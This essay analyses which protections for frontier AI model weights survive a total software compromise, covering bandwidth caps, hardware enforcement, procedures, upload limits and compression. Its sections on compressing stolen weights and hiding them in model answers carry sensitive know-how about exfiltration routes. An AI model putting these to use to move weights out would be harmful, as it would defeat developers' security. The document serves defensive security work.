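# Which protections for AI model weights still hold when all the software is compromised

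## What is being protected, and why does it matter which controls rely on software?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Chips combine these numbers with the user's input to compute the output, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, try to prevent exfiltration, the theft of weights by moving a copy out of the environment that protects them. Their protective measures, called controls, include encrypting files, limiting who can log in, monitoring the network, locking the building and vetting staff.

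Most controls are software or depend on it. A rule about who may open a file holds only while nobody has taken over the operating system that applies it. A few controls don't depend on software, such as leaving two machines without a cable between them, so that no code on either can send data to the other by cable. The difference matters because skilled attackers keep finding flaws in software. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counted 21 high-severity flaws in nine years in OpenSSL, a widely used program for securing internet traffic, and concluded that capable attackers probably know of several unreported flaws at any given time.

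### The weights and where copies of them sit

Weights attract thieves because they contain the result of everything that went into training. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A thief pays only to run the model and also avoids any monitoring and usage limits on the developer's own service. Running the model also requires its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but the architecture contains much less information, and a thief might infer it from the weights.

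The size of the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up. Developers of the leading closed models mostly keep their parameter counts to themselves, so an open model has to serve as the example. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and gave its size as one trillion parameters. At one byte each, that makes 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. At two bytes each, which is also a common format, it makes 2 terabytes. (Nobody needs to steal Kimi K2, since anybody can download it.)

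*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights or pass them on in conversation, and that moving them covertly is harder than moving a small file. By contrast, a brief chat or a glimpse of a screen can give away a research idea, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). But a terabyte is small for a data centre, where a single network port running at 100 gigabits per second could in principle carry it in 80 seconds. The size of the weights therefore helps the defender only if something keeps the outgoing data rate far below what ordinary equipment allows.

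The weights also exist in more than one copy, and each needs guarding. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe how data moves through such a facility. The weights are stored on disks that many servers share, and training adds frequent checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. To run the model, a server typically reads the weights into its main memory, called host memory, and passes them to the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Each accelerator keeps its share in fast memory inside the same package and reads it repeatedly as it produces tokens. A large model spreads over several accelerators, which exchange data over links such as NVLink within a rack and InfiniBand between racks. During training, that traffic includes parameter updates.

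Encryption can protect model weights in storage and in transit, but not during computation, at least in the systems that developers use today. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that sensitive data has to exist unencrypted while chips compute on it. Every working system therefore contains a readable copy of the weights, surrounded by a good deal of software.

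### The layers of software

A server runs a stack of programs, each relying on those beneath it. The table starts at the bottom of the stack and ends with the network and the systems administrators use to run the whole site.

| Layer | What it does | What an attacker who controls it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Device firmware | Starts and runs the motherboard, network cards, storage controllers and accelerators | Keep a foothold that survives a reinstalled operating system or a new disk |
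| Management controller | Lets administrators monitor and restart a server remotely, through a small separate processor | Change how the server starts and install altered firmware, without touching the operating system |
| Hypervisor | Divides one physical machine into several virtual ones | Read or alter the memory of every virtual machine on the server, unless hardware shields that memory |
| Operating system | Runs programs and decides which files and memory each may use | Read decrypted weights in host memory and switch off the security tools on that machine |
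| Drivers | Pass work and data between the operating system and the accelerators | Send the accelerator unauthorised jobs and copy weights back out of its memory, unless the chip blocks this |
| Inference server | Loads the model and answers users' requests | Hide pieces of the weights in what look like ordinary answers |
| Switch operating system | Directs traffic between machines | Copy or redirect traffic and open routes that the network's rules forbid |
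| Identity system | Decides which people and machines may log in, and to what | Create a valid login for any account, including an administrator's |
| Logging system | Records events and raises alarms | Delete or forge the evidence of a theft |

An attacker doesn't need all nine. Suppose someone steals an administrator's login and uses it to reach the management controllers, which usually have their own network. From there the attacker installs altered startup firmware, which loads an altered operating system that reads the weights from host memory. The attacker can then send the weights out over the management network, a route that IAPS lists alongside the main network and covert channels. Monitoring only the main network would miss the transfer.

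A compromise is most serious in the lower layers of software. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant that AI data centres face, because firmware runs below the operating system with high privileges and can bypass many of the usual defences. A security tool on the operating system gets all its information about the machine through the layers beneath it, so an attacker who controls those layers can give it false information. The usual remedy is a hardware root of trust, a fixed component that checks each piece of software before it runs. This blocks code that the vendor hasn't signed, but it doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in signed code.

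### The trusted computing base and total software compromise

A guarantee's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Security engineers call a component "trusted" if the guarantee depends on it, whether or not it is trustworthy. For example, the base for a rule that only five named engineers may read a certain file includes the operating system, the identity system, the hypervisor if there is one, the firmware, the management controller and the processor. Together these involve many millions of lines of code. When the protection is the absence of a cable, the base is little more than the wall and the people who might run a cable through it.

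Designers try to shrink the trusted computing base. For example, Thiergart and colleagues single out a research design called Ascend-CC because it excludes the server's main processor from the base, so the accelerator protects its memory without relying on the host.

The trusted computing base also determines how much security a defender gains from having many controls. RAND recommends four independent security layers against ordinary operations by capable states and eight against their top-priority operations. The benefit of several layers depends largely on that independence. If, for illustration, an attacker has a one in ten chance of beating each of four independent layers, the chance of beating all four is 0.1^4, or one in ten thousand. But if all four run on the same operating system, and the attacker has a one in ten chance of taking that over, the chance of beating all four is at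 least one in ten. A list of controls doesn't show this difference unless it includes what each control depends on.

Total software compromise is the assumption that an attacker controls all changeable code on the hosts and network devices: operating systems, hypervisors, management controllers, drivers, applications, and any firmware that an update can replace. The attacker also has every password and key that this code can read. Under this assumption, the attacker still cannot alter a circuit, rewrite startup code that the factory fixed permanently into a chip, break sound encryption without the key, or push more data through a link than it can carry. A control is software-independent if its stated guarantee still holds against this attacker.

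Few real intrusions come close to compromising all the software. Assuming that one does is a useful test even for someone who thinks it unlikely, because it shows which guarantees depend on the software having no flaws. Whether developers should plan for such an intrusion is a separate question, which depends partly on how quickly AI systems learn to find those flaws.

The assumption is also narrow. It grants the attacker nothing outside software, and three omissions matter most:

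- Physical entry. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to attack a developer includes evading door controls, planting small devices, armed break-in and military takeover. Some of this is cheap: a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.
- Bribed or coerced staff. The same catalogue covers bribery, extortion, and getting an agent hired.
- Altered chips. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security mechanism.

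These also matter, because a control that doesn't depend on software depends on something else. Leaving out a cable, for example, doesn't protect against a technician who is bribed to install one. RAND argues more generally that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a control that survives compromised software also has to withstand these three.

A distillation attack is another way to obtain some of a model's abilities, but it falls outside the definition of exfiltration because it doesn't copy the weights. The attacker sends the model large numbers of ordinary queries and trains an imitation on the answers. Most of the controls that guard the weights don't affect such an attack.

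### Attackers and security levels

Some attackers could take over more of the software than others. The field's terms for these differences come from RAND, which in 2024 defined five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given security level should be able to stop attackers in the class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions, which describe each class by the people, time and money that go into a single operation.

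| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
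| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | SL5 |

Between the last two rows, the budget grows a hundredfold, while the number of operations the top states can run each year falls from more than 100 at OC4 to only a handful at OC5. The claimed protection also weakens, from an SL4 system that "can likely thwart" most attacks of its class to an SL5 system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most attacks of its own class.

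Starting at SL4, RAND no longer accepts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the points on which security depends, and wants the critical assumptions built into hardware. The roughly thirty experts it interviewed disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everybody, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. This disagreement is a good reason to look at what each control can guarantee before relying on its security level.

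In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that draws on government specialists and engineers from AI developers and data centre firms, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its draft standard, which keeps the same top attacker. That attacker is equivalent to about 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that organisations could build SL5 facilities now with proven technology if the facilities only run finished models and accept fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. Protecting such a facility is a much narrower job than protecting a company that trains new models every few months.

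### Three kinds of control that don't rest on software

Controls that might still work when all the software is compromised rely on physics, hardware logic or human procedure. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues has an example of each.

Physics-enforced controls rely on distance, the capacity of a link, a missing connection or the weakening of signals. The draft calls for a physical limit on the bandwidth out of the weight enclave, the isolated part of the network where systems with direct access to the weights run. The simplest version is a line too slow to carry the weights out in any useful time, whatever the computers at either end send.

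Hardware-enforced controls rely on circuits whose behaviour the attacker's software can't change. For example, circuits in an accelerator can block the host from reading the accelerator's memory, so an attacker who controls the host's operating system still can't copy the weights from the chip.

Procedural controls depend on people following rules. The draft requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times in the hardened rooms that house the protected network. An attacker who controls all the software in the building can't remove the second person from the room, but bribing both people would defeat the rule.

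## How do you decide which group a control belongs to?

The name of a control is a poor guide to its group. A "hardware firewall" is usually a computer that runs a firewall program, and a steel door may open on command from a server. To sort a control, trace what its guarantee depends on:

1. State the exact guarantee. "Protects the weights" is too vague to test. "No more than 1 megabit per second leaves the weight enclave over this line" names a route, an amount and a time, so it can pass or fail.
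2. Name what enforces the guarantee, what configures the enforcer, and what reports on it. These are often separate components.
3. Replace every changeable program on the hosts and network devices with one that the attacker wrote.
4. Ask whether the guarantee still holds. If it does, the control belongs to the group of whatever still enforces it: physics, hardware or procedure. If the attacker now controls any step that the guarantee needs, it's a software control, whatever else it contains.

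Some steps can fail without breaking the guarantee. Suppose a monitoring program counts the traffic on a slow line. If an attacker falsifies the count, the line stays just as slow, so the limit still holds. But if a program can change the configuration to raise the limit, an attacker who controls that program can raise it too.

You classify each guarantee a device provides, rather than the device as a whole. For example, an attacker who controls the computers at both ends of a slow line can't make the line faster but can stop using it. The line therefore limits how fast the weights can be stolen over it, but doesn't keep the service running.

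The test treats 500 lines of carefully checked code the same as an operating system with millions of lines. This loses detail, but it lets two people sort a control without first agreeing on how good its code is. Anyone who wants to make an exception for a small program can list it in the trusted computing base and argue for it there.

### Preventing, bounding and revealing theft

Guarantees that pass the test still differ in strength. A missing cable prevents theft by that route. A slow line only bounds theft, since up to a fixed amount of data can still get out each day. Other controls reveal theft to the owner after a copy has left.

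Bounding works for weights because they are large. Over a line that carries one bit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years to leak. A typical 256-bit encryption key would leak over the same line in just over four minutes, so a cap that protects the weights may not protect the keys that decrypt them.

Rivest and Wack worked on a similar problem for elections in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (2006), written for the committee drafting US guidelines for voting machines. They call a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the election result. They reasoned that nobody can show a complex program to be free of errors, so people should be able to check the result without trusting the program.

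A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its own memory fails this definition, because the only record comes from the suspect software. In their view, it still fails if sample machines are tested on election day, since such a test checks for faulty software and can't show whether the fault changed the result. The machine passes if it also prints a paper record that each voter checks, because recounting the paper records can expose a false total.

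Rivest and Wack also distinguish strong from weak software independence. A system is strongly software-independent if officials can correct a detected error without rerunning the election, for instance because the law accepts the paper records as ballots. It is weakly software-independent if the paper records can only show that something went wrong.

In the terms used for weights, both forms reveal a problem, and the strong form also repairs it. The analogy fails at repair because a developer can't recall a copied model, and the thief can make more copies. Officials can rerun an election even after the worst outcome. Rivest and Wack mention a voting system that could store only 3,000 votes instead of the intended 10,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials reran part of the election. Revealing a theft of weights still helps the developer close the route the thief used and find an accomplice,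 but it's the weakest of the three guarantees for weights.

Rivest and Wack point out that their definition covers only the correctness of the result, and that one could define software independence for voter privacy separately. Weight theft is more like a breach of ballot secrecy than a false count, because a recount cannot restore secrecy.

Evidence is also harder to get for weights than for votes. A paper record works because the voter knows how she voted and can compare, but nobody in a data centre knows the outgoing bits that way. Write-once storage keeps an attacker from deleting entries later, but a compromised server can write false ones from the start. To reveal theft independently of software, the owner needs an instrument that the attacker's code can't reach, such as a fixed circuit that counts the bits on the outgoing line and shows the total on its own display.

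Combining a bound with such a counter comes closest to the strong form. At 1 megabit per second, sending out a terabyte takes about 93 days. If the counter shows unexplained traffic on day ten, the owner can cut the line when only about a tenth of the model has been copied, and an incomplete copy is probably worth far less than a whole one.

### One limit, built four ways

Suppose a developer wants to let at most 1 megabit of data per second leave the weight enclave. (This figure is illustrative; the right cap depends on the model's size and how long it must stay secret.) Engineers could implement this limit in at least four ways.

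| How the limit is built | What enforces it | What sets the number | What remains under total software compromise | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule | A program | The same program | Nothing | Software |
| Rate limiter in a switch chip | A circuit | The switch's operating system | A circuit that enforces the attacker's number | Software |
| Link that can't carry more | The properties of the line | Whoever built the line | The full limit | Physics |
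| Hand-carried drives, with no link | The missing link, and people at the door | The size and number of drives they let through | A limit on drives, with contents the attacker chooses | Physics and procedure |

The firewall is the simplest case. A program counts outgoing data and discards anything over a limit. An attacker who controls the firewall can delete that rule, and data can then leave as fast as the port allows.

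A rate limit enforced by a switch chip is a software control, because the switch's operating system sets the rate. A circuit in the chip adds permission to send at a steady rate, subtracts some for every packet, and drops packets when none is left. No program on a server can exceed this limit, so it holds against an attacker who has taken over only the servers. But the rate is a number stored in the chip, and an attacker who also controls the switch can change it to 100 gigabits per second. The circuit will then enforce the new rate.

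Physics limits how fast the slow link can carry data. Without errors, a line can carry at most C = B log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second, where B is the range of frequencies the line passes, in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A line that passes 100,000 hertz, with a signal a thousand times as powerful as the noise, can carry just under 1 megabit per second. Better software at both ends can approach this limit but never exceed it. Even an attacker who doubled the signal power would raise the capacity by only about 10 percent.

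Buyers can easily end up with a weaker control. If an ordinary network port is set to 10 megabits per second, a program can set it back to 1,000, so the only guaranteed limit is the hardware's fastest mode. That limit also covers only one link, so a second cable for remote management would need its own.

Thiergart and colleagues want transfers that exceed the enclave's limit to travel on hand-carried, encrypted drives, which leaves no link to speed up. People at the door can count the drives but can't tell what's on them, because any computer they might use to check runs the attacker's code. One 20-terabyte drive per day averages about 1.9 gigabits per second, nearly two thousand times the limit on the line. To match that limit, the daily drive could hold only about 11 gigabytes.

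Encryption doesn't protect the weights if the compromised server does the encrypting, because the attacker can send the 256-bit key out over the slow line in less than a thousandth of a second. An accomplice then needs only a copy of the drive, so protecting the weights depends on the people who carry the drive and the people who receive it.

In the SL5 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues describe their cap on outbound data both as a "physical bandwidth limitation" and as "hardware-enforced rate limiting". A buyer could take the first phrase to mean a low-capacity line and the second to mean the switch chip, which fails the test. They presumably mean a cap that no software can raise, since they want it to hold even when attackers get past everything else, but the draft would be clearer if it said who may change the limit.

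### The Therac-25: the same error with and without interlocks

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government files. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had built the older Therac-20 with mechanical interlocks that kept it from running in a dangerous state and independent circuits that monitored the beam. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for this work and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protections.

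Two of the overdoses happened in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. An operator entered a treatment and then corrected it during the about eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets. The program checked for corrections only during the first part of that time and missed this one. The screen showed the corrected treatment while the machine kept some of the old settings.

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. A physicist found it by tracing blown fuses to the unusual ways new students edited the settings. The protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt.

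This is close to a controlled comparison. The guarantee is that the beam never turns on with the wrong settings. When the program was faulty, the Therac-20's circuits still enforced that guarantee, but nothing on the Therac-25 did. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had done the opposite of step three of the test by leaving out programming errors altogether. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10^-11, without justification. After the accidents, AECL's first repair plan included both a software change to shut off the beam after a single high reading and a new circuit board to do the same thing independently of the software.

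Leveson and Turner warn against blaming such accidents on a single cause, and they also fault the testing, the documentation and the manufacturer's slow response. The Tyler error happened through an unlucky sequence of keystrokes, whereas an attacker would choose the sequence, so the case for independent hardware is stronger when the danger is theft. Their remark that with complex software "there will always be another bug" also strengthens that case.

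### Hardware that software configures

Three decades later, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that survive. Such a backup has the same weakness as the rate limiter in the switch chip. Most chips keep their settings in registers, small storage cells that programs can write to, and a control's group depends on who can write to its registers and when.

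If a program can change the register at any time, the control counts as software. Some chips let a program lock the register until the next restart. Because an attacker can usually force a restart, the guarantee then depends on the code that runs first afterward, and the control counts as hardware only if the factory fixed that code permanently. A setting that the factory burns into the chip, or that a technician makes with a soldered connection, counts as hardware because no program can change it.

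NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue on which many US security standards build, is the nearest official precedent for ranking controls by what enforces them. Its control SC-49 covers hardware that separates security domains, which are parts of a system with different security rules, and enforces the policy between them. A separate control, SC-50, covers the same job done in software. In its discussion of SC-49, NIST ranks the hardware approach above the software one.

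SC-49 has no requirement about who configures the hardware, though. Under another control, SC-39(1), NIST gives hardware memory management as an example of a hardware mechanism that keeps programs apart. The memory management circuit checks every use of memory against a table that the operating system writes, so an attacker who controls the operating system can rewrite the table. NIST claims only that hardware separation is "generally less susceptible to compromise", which is fair, since an attacker who has taken over one ordinary program still can't get past the circuit. But that is a weaker claim than saying the separation holds when all the software is compromised.

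Thiergart and colleagues close part of this gap when they apply SC-49 to accelerators. They require the accelerator, not the host, to control the settings that block the host from the accelerator's memory, so even the host's most privileged programs can't override them. The protection then no longer depends on the host's software, but the accelerator has its own firmware, which could also be compromised.

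### Updatable firmware

The same draft calls for accelerators that accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer and check the signature with keys built into the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues reason that firmware implements all the other security mechanisms, so anyone who can modify it can switch off memory isolation, attestation and the encrypted data paths.

The guarantee that a chip won't install unsigned firmware counts as hardware-enforced if a circuit or permanent startup code checks the signature. It is easy to confuse with the guarantee that the chip keeps the host out of its memory, which depends on the firmware working correctly once it's running, and a valid signature doesn't ensure that. An attacker might exploit a flaw in the current version, install an older signed version with a known flaw (unless the chip refuses old versions), or steal the manufacturer's signing key.

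A guarantee that depends on updatable firmware belongs in the software group. Chip designers could reasonably object that most attackers will never control the firmware, and they could call the control hardware-enforced as long as the firmware has no exploitable flaw and the signing key stays secret. Those conditions are useful to know, but they are the kind people attach to software.

A physical switch can stop any program from replacing stored firmware. SC-51 in the NIST catalogue calls for hardware that blocks changes to chosen firmware, and a procedure for authorised people to turn the block off by hand for an update and turn it back on before normal operation resumes. An attacker may still be able to exploit a flaw in the running copy, but restarting from the protected copy removes whatever the attacker changed in memory.

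### Encryption and the place where the key sits

Compromising all the software doesn't break the mathematics of sound encryption, but it gives the attacker every key that the operating system can read. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want each accelerator to keep its keys in a secure element, a dedicated component that the host can't read. This protects the key from copying but not necessarily from misuse. If the component decrypts whatever the host sends it, the attacker can send it the encrypted weights and get them back decrypted. The secure element then still guarantees that the key never leaves the chip, but not that the host can't read the weights. To guarantee that too, the decrypted weights also have to stay inside hardware that the host can't read.

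Checking a signature is an easier case because it takes only a public key, so there's no secret to steal. An attacker would instead target the program that does the checking, the stored copy of the public key, or whatever acts on the result.

Rules that require two people to approve an action can have the same weakness. Thiergart and colleagues accept two kinds of technical enforcement: split knowledge, in which each person holds part of a key, and approval workflows. An approval workflow is a program, so an attacker who controls it can mark any request as approved. Split knowledge is safer while the parts stay off compromised machines, but if both people type their parts into the same compromised computer, the attacker gets the whole key.

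### Controls that need two groups at once

The write-protection in SC-51 needs both a circuit and a procedure. It fails if technicians leave the block off after an update or if a program can get around it. Such a control belongs in both groups because either failure breaks the guarantee. The hand-carried drives belong in both for the same reason.

When two mechanisms can each do the whole job, the guarantee survives if either of them does. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on every network connection between facilities. If one supplier's device has a flaw, the other still protects the traffic. That makes a real attack harder, but if both devices run updatable firmware, total software compromise defeats both at once.

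A similar proposal for elections would have let voters check their votes on two electronic systems made by different vendors. Rivest and Wack recommended dropping this option because both checks still depended on software.

They also mention "poll worker-independence", which suggests examining the procedural part of a control by repeating the test with the staff replaced by people who work for the attacker. A slow line with no technician nearby would do well on this test, but the hand-carried drives would not.

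### How the standards group their controls

The NIST catalogue groups controls by subject, such as access control or system and communications protection. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues keeps those groups and also divides its architecture into network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security. Neither document sorts controls by physics, hardware and procedure, though some other standard may.

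None of these headings determines which group a control belongs to. Physical security, for example, includes entrances with two interlocking doors, and NIST notes that either an automated controller or a guard can operate them. The entrance belongs to the software group if the controller runs changeable code, and to the procedural group if a guard works the doors by hand.

Even a control's number isn't enough to decide which group it belongs to. SC-41 lets an organisation disable a computer's connection ports either physically or logically, and NIST calls the physical option stronger. An attacker who controls the software can turn a port back on if it was disabled in software, but not if it was physically removed. Two companies can therefore both truthfully report that they comply with SC-41, even though only one of them may have a control that still works after the software is compromised.

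## How much theft can a limit on outbound data prevent?

A link that physically can't carry more than a set rate still limits theft when all the software is compromised. How much it helps depends on how long the weights would take to leave at that rate:

time to steal = compressed size of the weights / (outbound rate × share of that rate the thief can use)

The compressed size is the smallest file from which the thief can rebuild a useful model. The outbound rate is the total across every route out. The share is less than one if the thief has to leave room for ordinary traffic or hide the stolen data inside normal-looking answers.

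The times below are for a model with a trillion parameters and a thief who can use the line's full bandwidth. The top row is an uncompressed copy at one byte per parameter. The other rows use compression levels discussed in research on weight theft, though there is little evidence for the bottom one.

| Size of the stolen file | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 100 kilobits per second |
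|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte (8 bits per parameter) | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| 144 gigabytes (1.15 bits) | 19 minutes | 13 days | 133 days |
| 62.5 gigabytes (0.5 bits) | 8 minutes | 6 days | 58 days |
| 12.5 gigabytes (0.1 bits) | 100 seconds | 28 hours | 12 days |

Only the times for a share of one, where stolen weights take up all the outbound traffic, are guaranteed. A developer can run programs that inspect outgoing traffic and discard anything that doesn't look like an answer, but an attacker who controls all the software controls those programs too. The attacker could then fill the line with weights, though customers might notice that their answers had stopped arriving. A developer who assumes a smaller share is relying on the attacker to hold back to avoid being noticed.

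The cap depends on how long the weights have to stay secret. Suppose that is two years, because newer models will have overtaken this one by then. At about 127 kilobits per second, a plain copy of the trillion-parameter model takes two years to leave. If the thief can compress it to 1.15 bits per parameter, the cap has to drop to about 18 kilobits per second, and at 0.1 bits per parameter, to about 1.6 kilobits per second.

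### Greenblatt's argument for upload limits

Such a low cap is practical only if the model can still serve customers under it. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argued that this may be possible because a language model's answers are text, which takes up very little space. He compared the size of the weights with the total data the model's servers must send out over the model's lifetime. If that total is smaller than the weights, the developer can cap uploads at the total and keep serving customers, and even a thief who controls every server can't get a full copy out.

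He expects a small total because a developer that used far more computing power to run its best model than to train it would do better to train a better model. He therefore expects the model to process at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps fewer. Under Chinchilla scaling, a common rule for training efficiently, a model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Most of the tokens it processes in use are prompts, which it reads but doesn't have to send out. He concluded that a model might generate about as many tokens as it has parameters.

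That conclusion is at the favourable end of a wide range. Multiplying 20 tokens per parameter by ten or a hundred gives 200 to 2,000, and even if nine-tenths of those tokens are prompts, the model still generates 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Greenblatt calls this ratio his main source of uncertainty and says that better estimates depend on figures that only the developers have.

He worked through an example with a future GPT-6, using guessed figures. He put the compressed weights of GPT-4 at 10^12 bytes, or 1 terabyte, and assumed ten times as many parameters in each generation, which makes 10^14 bytes for GPT-6. He then supposed that GPT-6 writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on Earth, or 8 × 10^14 tokens in total. At 0.1 bits per token, the books take up 10^13 bytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. As a check, he started from a claim by OpenAI's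 chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Assuming that a tenth came from GPT-4 and that output grows tenfold per generation, he got 2 × 10^14 tokens over six months.

The figure of 0.1 bits per token matters most here, because an uncompressed token takes about 17 bits. To reach it, Greenblatt would put copies of a weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected data centre. The weak model predicts each next token of the strong model's answer, and a method called arithmetic coding uses few bits for tokens that it predicted well. A token with a predicted probability of p takes −log₂(p) bits, so a token given a 90 percent probability takes 0.15 bits and one given 1 percent takes 6.6. The copy outside makes the same predictions and uses them to turn the bits back into text.

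Fabien Roger tested this idea in an appendix to the post. He trained a small model to imitate a larger one and found that it predicted the larger model's answers well enough to compress them to less than 1 bit per token. Reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures, such as training the larger model to write more predictably. At 1 bit per token, the 8 billion books take up 10^14 bytes, the same as the weights, so the example no longer has any margin.

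Greenblatt suggests other ways to reduce the total data sent out. If the model writes several drafts and picks one, only the chosen draft has to leave, and the model's intermediate reasoning can usually stay inside. Researchers who use the model heavily can work in an adjoining data centre with its own upload limit.

He gave the proposal about a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to defeat the building's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would at least be a useful defence. These are one person's guesses, and he says that he isn't a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post. He also points out that no cap can stop an attacker who controls the servers from running the model there, unmonitored.

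### How far a thief can compress the weights

Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed models still have to answer quickly. A thief can accept a file that needs extra training before it works again. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much smaller the file can get under this looser requirement.

The compression method splits each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest entry in a short list of typical groups, so the file stores only the list and which entry replaces each group. It then compresses the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. After decompression, the damaged model was trained on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of the 7 trillion its developer had used. The results below are for Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters.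 MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Bits per parameter | MMLU score (%) | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| 1.15 | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| 0.58 | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| Random weights, same extra training | 25.6 | 6.07 |

Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits per parameter as 16-fold compression without a loss of performance, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold compression. Performance also falls in a way that the multiple-choice test MMLU doesn't pick up. The MMLU score barely changes, while the loss rises from 3.28 to 3.69, which means that the model gives the correct next token about a third less probability on average. If a thief's copy starts at one byte per parameter, the compression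 is only about 7-fold, because the copy is already half the size.

It isn't clear whether frontier models compress better or worse than this. The score of a larger model, Qwen2-7B, fell from 70.5 to 61.2 percent at 2.26 bits per parameter, but it got only a twentieth of the extra training. Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, seemed to compress better, and its weights stayed close to the originals down to 0.1 bits per parameter. The paper's most alarming figure, 160-fold compression, comes from this result, but Brown and colleagues measured only the error in the weights and didn't test whether the compressed Llama could still answer questions.

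They also estimated how long it would take to steal a model from a public service. In their scenario, the thief controls the accounts of 200,000 of the service's 100 million daily users and hides data in at most a tenth of the bits in the answers those accounts receive. The model has 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, and the thief compresses it 32-fold. These assumptions give the following times.

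| What each account receives per day | Plain copy | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the developer has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the chance that it goes unnoticed for T days is 0.999^T. For the text service, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from about 0.25 percent to 83 percent.

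Compressing the weights 32-fold leaves half a bit per parameter, slightly less than the level at which the small Qwen model lost 8 points on MMLU. At the better-supported 14-fold, stealing the weights through the text service would take about 430 days. The type of output matters more than the difference between these two ratios, since a single image a day makes the theft about fifty times faster. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on servers that send out only text and generating images and voice elsewhere.

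A developer can also try to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but its compressed file was only 3 to 10 percent larger. They prefer a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. The watermark survived moderate further training, but they didn't test it against a thief who tries to remove it, and it can reveal a theft only after it has happened. They also mention inference verification, a 2025 proposal by Rinberg and others that makes it harder to hide weight data in a model's answers.

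### How far a developer can compress the answers

Compression also helps the defender, because smaller answers allow a lower cap. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how small compression can make answers. Two of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they used for much of the study.

Their most dependable result is for lossless compression, where the user gets exactly the text the model wrote. They used arithmetic coding with a small open model, and gave it add-ons trained on particular topics, such as code or business writing. On real chatbot conversations, the right add-on reduced the compressed size from 18 to 9 percent of the original. Choosing the add-on automatically from the user's prompt gave 10 percent. That is roughly 1.5 bits per token, a little worse than in Roger's test, where the small model was trained on the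 larger model's answers.

If the wording can change, the strong model can first shorten its answer as much as possible. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced the size to 3 to 4 percent, or about 0.6 bits per token of the original answer.

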